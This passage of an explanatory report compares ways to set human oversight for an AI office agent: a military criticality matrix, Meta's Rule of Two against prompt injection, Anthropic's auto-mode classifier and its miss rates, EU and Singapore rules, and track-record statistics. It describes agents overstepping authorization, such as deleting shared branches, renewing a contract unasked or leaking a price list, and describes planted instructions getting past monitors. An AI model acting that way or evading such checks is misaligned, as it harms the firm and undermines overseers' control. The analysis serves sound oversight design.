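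| 5. No safety impact | The software controls nothing dangerous and supplies no safety information | The agent changes the colors in a calendar |

The top two categories differ in whether there is time to detect a fault and intervene. Ground speed was a good measure for farm machines partly because it also reflected the time available to intervene. Developers assign a category to each function of the software, so one agent can be in category 1 for sending emails and category 4 for giving advice.

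They then combine the category with the severity of the worst accident in a matrix. *Software Safety Functionality Hazard Assessment* (Whitford, 2015) reproduces this matrix. Each cell contains a software criticality index, where 1 is the most critical.

| Control category | Catastrophic: death, or a loss of $10 million or more | Critical: permanent partial disability, or $1 million to $10 million | Marginal: lost work days, or $100,000 to $1 million | Negligible: injury without lost work days, or under $100,000 |
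|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets how rigorously developers must check the software:

- At 1, they analyze its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth.
- At 2, they do the same without the code analysis.
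- At 3, they analyze only the requirements and architecture, and still test in depth.
- At 4, they do safety-specific testing.
- At 5, they need no safety-specific checks once safety engineers have confirmed the rating.

If developers skip tasks at index 1, the program manager has to prepare a formal assessment so that someone can accept a "high" risk. At index 2, the risk is "serious".

A small firm would have to rescale the severities, because almost anything its office agent could do would count as negligible. Suppose the manager divides the dollar thresholds by 100 and expects a leaked price list to cost $20,000, which makes the leak critical. Sending emails immediately then has an index of 1, a ten-minute wait with a scan makes it 2, and the arrangement in category 3 makes it 3. If the firm can't lose more than $1,000 through the payment card, ordering has an index of 4 even if nobody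 can intervene.

This approach avoids the circularity of using autonomy levels to decide how much human review an agent needs. A safeguard can lower the control category, but the extra analysis and testing that the index requires don't change that category. Developers also don't need to estimate how often the software will fail.

However, Cox's complaint about bands still applies. In the top row, the index jumps from 1 to 3 between critical and marginal, so a small change in the estimated loss can remove the requirement to analyze the design and the code. Whitford found that programs often stop analyzing once they have the index, then only label the safety requirements and test them. He says this produces, at best, evidence of the third level of rigor, however critical the software is. Even a program that does everything establishes only how carefully to check the software before use, so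 the operator still has to decide how closely to watch it afterwards.

### Counting dangerous properties

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) replaces ratings with a count. It is a defense against prompt injection, the planting of instructions in text that an agent reads. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties if it works autonomously:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
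- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three at once must have human approval or another reliable form of validation. Meta also lets an agent change its combination during a session, as long as the change doesn't make an attack possible. For example, an agent could research a question on the web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens private files.

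Counting the properties works here because a serious attack of this kind needs a way in, something worth reaching and a way to affect it or send it out, so removing any one of these prevents the attack. The rule is much less useful for dangers that don't need all three. One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that can change production systems but reads only data from trusted authors. It has two properties and may therefore work without approval, although it could still delete a database by mistake. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

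The office agent has all three properties, since it reads suppliers' emails, can open confidential files and sends replies. The manager could either let it read only messages from trusted senders or approve everything it changes or sends. If "changes" is taken literally, it includes moving an invoice to another folder, and the manager would have to approve 103 actions instead of only the 43 replies, deletions and orders.

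### Letting a model judge the context

A language model can judge each action in light of what the user asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that does this only for actions that two simpler rules don't settle:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, run without review. So do specific kinds of action that the user has chosen to always allow, but auto mode suspends blanket permissions such as unrestricted use of shell commands.
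2. File edits inside the project folder also run without review, because the user can inspect them through version control.
3. A classifier, which is a language model that decides whether to allow or block an action, checks everything else. This includes shell commands, web requests, outside tools, new sub-agents and changes to files elsewhere.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve an action it should block, or tool results, which might contain planted instructions. It has more than 20 default rules against actions such as destroying data, sending it outside, weakening security and bypassing review. It also checks whether the user authorized the action. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorize the agent to delete shared copies of the code from a server, but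 an explicit request might.

A quick yes-or-no check first blocks anything doubtful, then a slower check uses reasoning to review whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic tested both checks on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real excessive actions allowed | Artificial data leaks allowed |
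|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% comes from only 52 real examples, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. These figures are for a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and predate the trial with paid testers, in which auto mode allowed 11% of dangerous commands.

The slower stage greatly reduces interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm those actions would do. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and each wrongful block costs 10 cents. The quick check alone would be cheaper if a dangerous action that gets through costs more than about $78 on average. An operator could therefore use only the quick check for irreversible actions and both stages for the rest.

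When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, a person takes over, or the software ends the process if there is nobody to ask. Auto mode therefore combines the model's contextual judgment with fixed rules about privilege and reversibility, which apply first, and a count of blocked actions, which applies afterward.

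### Five results for one agent

The table compares the results for the office agent. The last column shows how the manager could easily get a more lenient result.

| Method | Result | An easy way to relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted score | 3.2 or 3.68, depending on the weights | Slow the agent down and cut its budget |
| Worst rating | 5, so the closest oversight | Take away its ability to send email |
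| Military matrix, rescaled | 1 for emails, 4 for orders | Hold emails while separate software scans them |
| Rule of Two | Three properties, so supervision | Let it read only messages from trusted senders |
| Judgment in context | Probably allows a delivery date and blocks the price list | Tell the agent explicitly that it may send the list |

The methods disagree about whether the agent needs closer oversight and whether that oversight should cover everything or only emails. The last column matters more than these disagreements, because managers in a hurry will look for the easiest change. Slowing the agent down does not protect the price list. Limiting it to trusted senders makes planted instructions less likely, but the agent could still attach the wrong file on its own. Holding and scanning emails helps in both cases if the scan can recognize the list, so here the matrix favors the most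 useful change that still lets the agent do its job.

### What official documents require

European law takes several factors into account but gives no formula for combining them. The European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces the AI Act's rule on human oversight, which covers only systems that the law classes as high-risk. Oversight has to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the organization that uses it, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

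- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- stop it in a safe state

For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces from a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

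The law doesn't mention "agents" as a category. *AI Agents Under EU Law* explains that an agent's duties depend on the field it works in, what it does and whose rights it affects. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, and a lower action rate or spending limit wouldn't change that. The office agent probably falls outside Article 14, since it answers suppliers and files invoices. It could become high-risk if the firm also used it to judge people's creditworthiness.

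None of these oversight duties apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late. By October, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated that month, the high-risk rules will apply from December 2, 2027, to uses that the act lists, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028, to AI built into regulated products.

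Providers therefore have no official method for deciding what is commensurate. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose rating the risk of each use and matching it to a form of oversight. Under their proposal, people take part in the decisions of medium- and high-risk systems, and monitor low-risk systems, stepping in when something goes wrong. But two firms could both put a person in the loop and have very different catch rates. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), compliance tests will probably range from simple checklists to expensive studies of how well oversight works. Showing whether people press a stop button in time requires a study, because a checklist can only confirm that the button exists.

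In January, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced guidance written specifically for agents, and IMDA published version 1.5 in May. The framework lists the scope of an agent's actions, their reversibility and the agent's autonomy among the factors that determine risk. It recommends human approval at significant points, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether that approval still works. Firms can monitor how often people override the agent and how long they take to respond. One example of such a point is a payment above a preset amount, so a single-number threshold can still trigger approval within the wider assessment.

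The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), is a scientific document, not a policy, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents proposes calibrating human decisions to each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Sensitivity would distinguish the email with the price list from a routine thank-you note, although both are equally irreversible. The report also describes responses between letting an agent continue and shutting it down. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework, for example, first limits how often an agent can use its tools, then isolates sensitive resources, and in critical cases permanently stops the agent. In this framework, the rate limit is a response to danger that another measure has detected.

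### Relaxing oversight after a good record

Bengio and colleagues would also let operators relax approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. They want developers to base these decisions on performance data instead of fixing an agent's autonomy in advance.

The rarer a harm must be, the longer the track record has to be. The manager needed 224 correct orders in a row to be 95% confident that no more than one in 75 was wrong. If the limit for leaks is one email in 1,000, the manager needs 2,995 safe emails in a row, or about 120 jobs. If a harm must not happen more than once in 100,000 actions, the manager needs about 300,000 safe actions in a row. A track record can therefore justify reducing oversight of frequent, minor mistakes much sooner than oversight of rare disasters.

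The agent also has to stay the same while the evidence accumulates. If its developer replaces the model after 60 jobs, half of the evidence is about a different agent. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends a new review when an agent gains tools, data access or autonomy, or moves to a different environment, if the change could affect the harm it can do. Frequent updates may prevent an agent from ever building a long enough record for its most dangerous actions.

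Relaxing oversight also reduces the evidence that would show it was a mistake. Suppose the manager starts reviewing only a random 10% of emails, and the share of bad emails later rises to one in 50. Even if the manager recognizes every bad email they review, about 500 emails will go out before they find a bad one, and about ten of those 500 will be bad.

### One number or several

A single number is easy to enforce and audit, and it leaves little to argue about. A manager who is behind schedule can't reinterpret $150, but could easily decide that a supplier is "trustworthy" or that a leak would be marginal instead of critical. Each measure added to a score also adds a weight to negotiate.

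A single number covers only the harm it measures. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that renews a document-signing subscription to continue its work. The vendor and amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody authorized it to enter into a new contract. A spending limit low enough to stop the renewal would also stop many ordinary invoices.

OpenAI suggests comparing agents by their "maximum completed effect", the most consequential thing an agent can do before it needs another independent decision. This accounts for spending, privilege, run length and reversibility together, and is closer to what the manager cares about than an average of six ratings. However, it can't be measured directly, and someone still has to decide whether a $1,000 loss is worse than a leaked price list.

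A more practical approach is to keep several simple limits separate instead of combining them into a score. OpenAI distinguishes limits that software enforces from advice that a reviewing model gives, and says advice should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically. For the office agent, the bank can enforce spending limits, the mail server can block confidential attachments to unapproved recipients, and the shared drive can keep deleted files for 30 days. A model can then review the actions those limits allow and stop them or send them to the manager, but it cannot raise a limit.

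If the model fails to detect a mistaken order, the firm still can't lose more than the budget. If the model detects an unauthorized contract that costs only $20, it can stop a mistake the spending limit would have allowed. The manager will get more false alarms than under any one of these rules alone, but can check and adjust each limit without agreeing on how many dollars a leaked file is worth.
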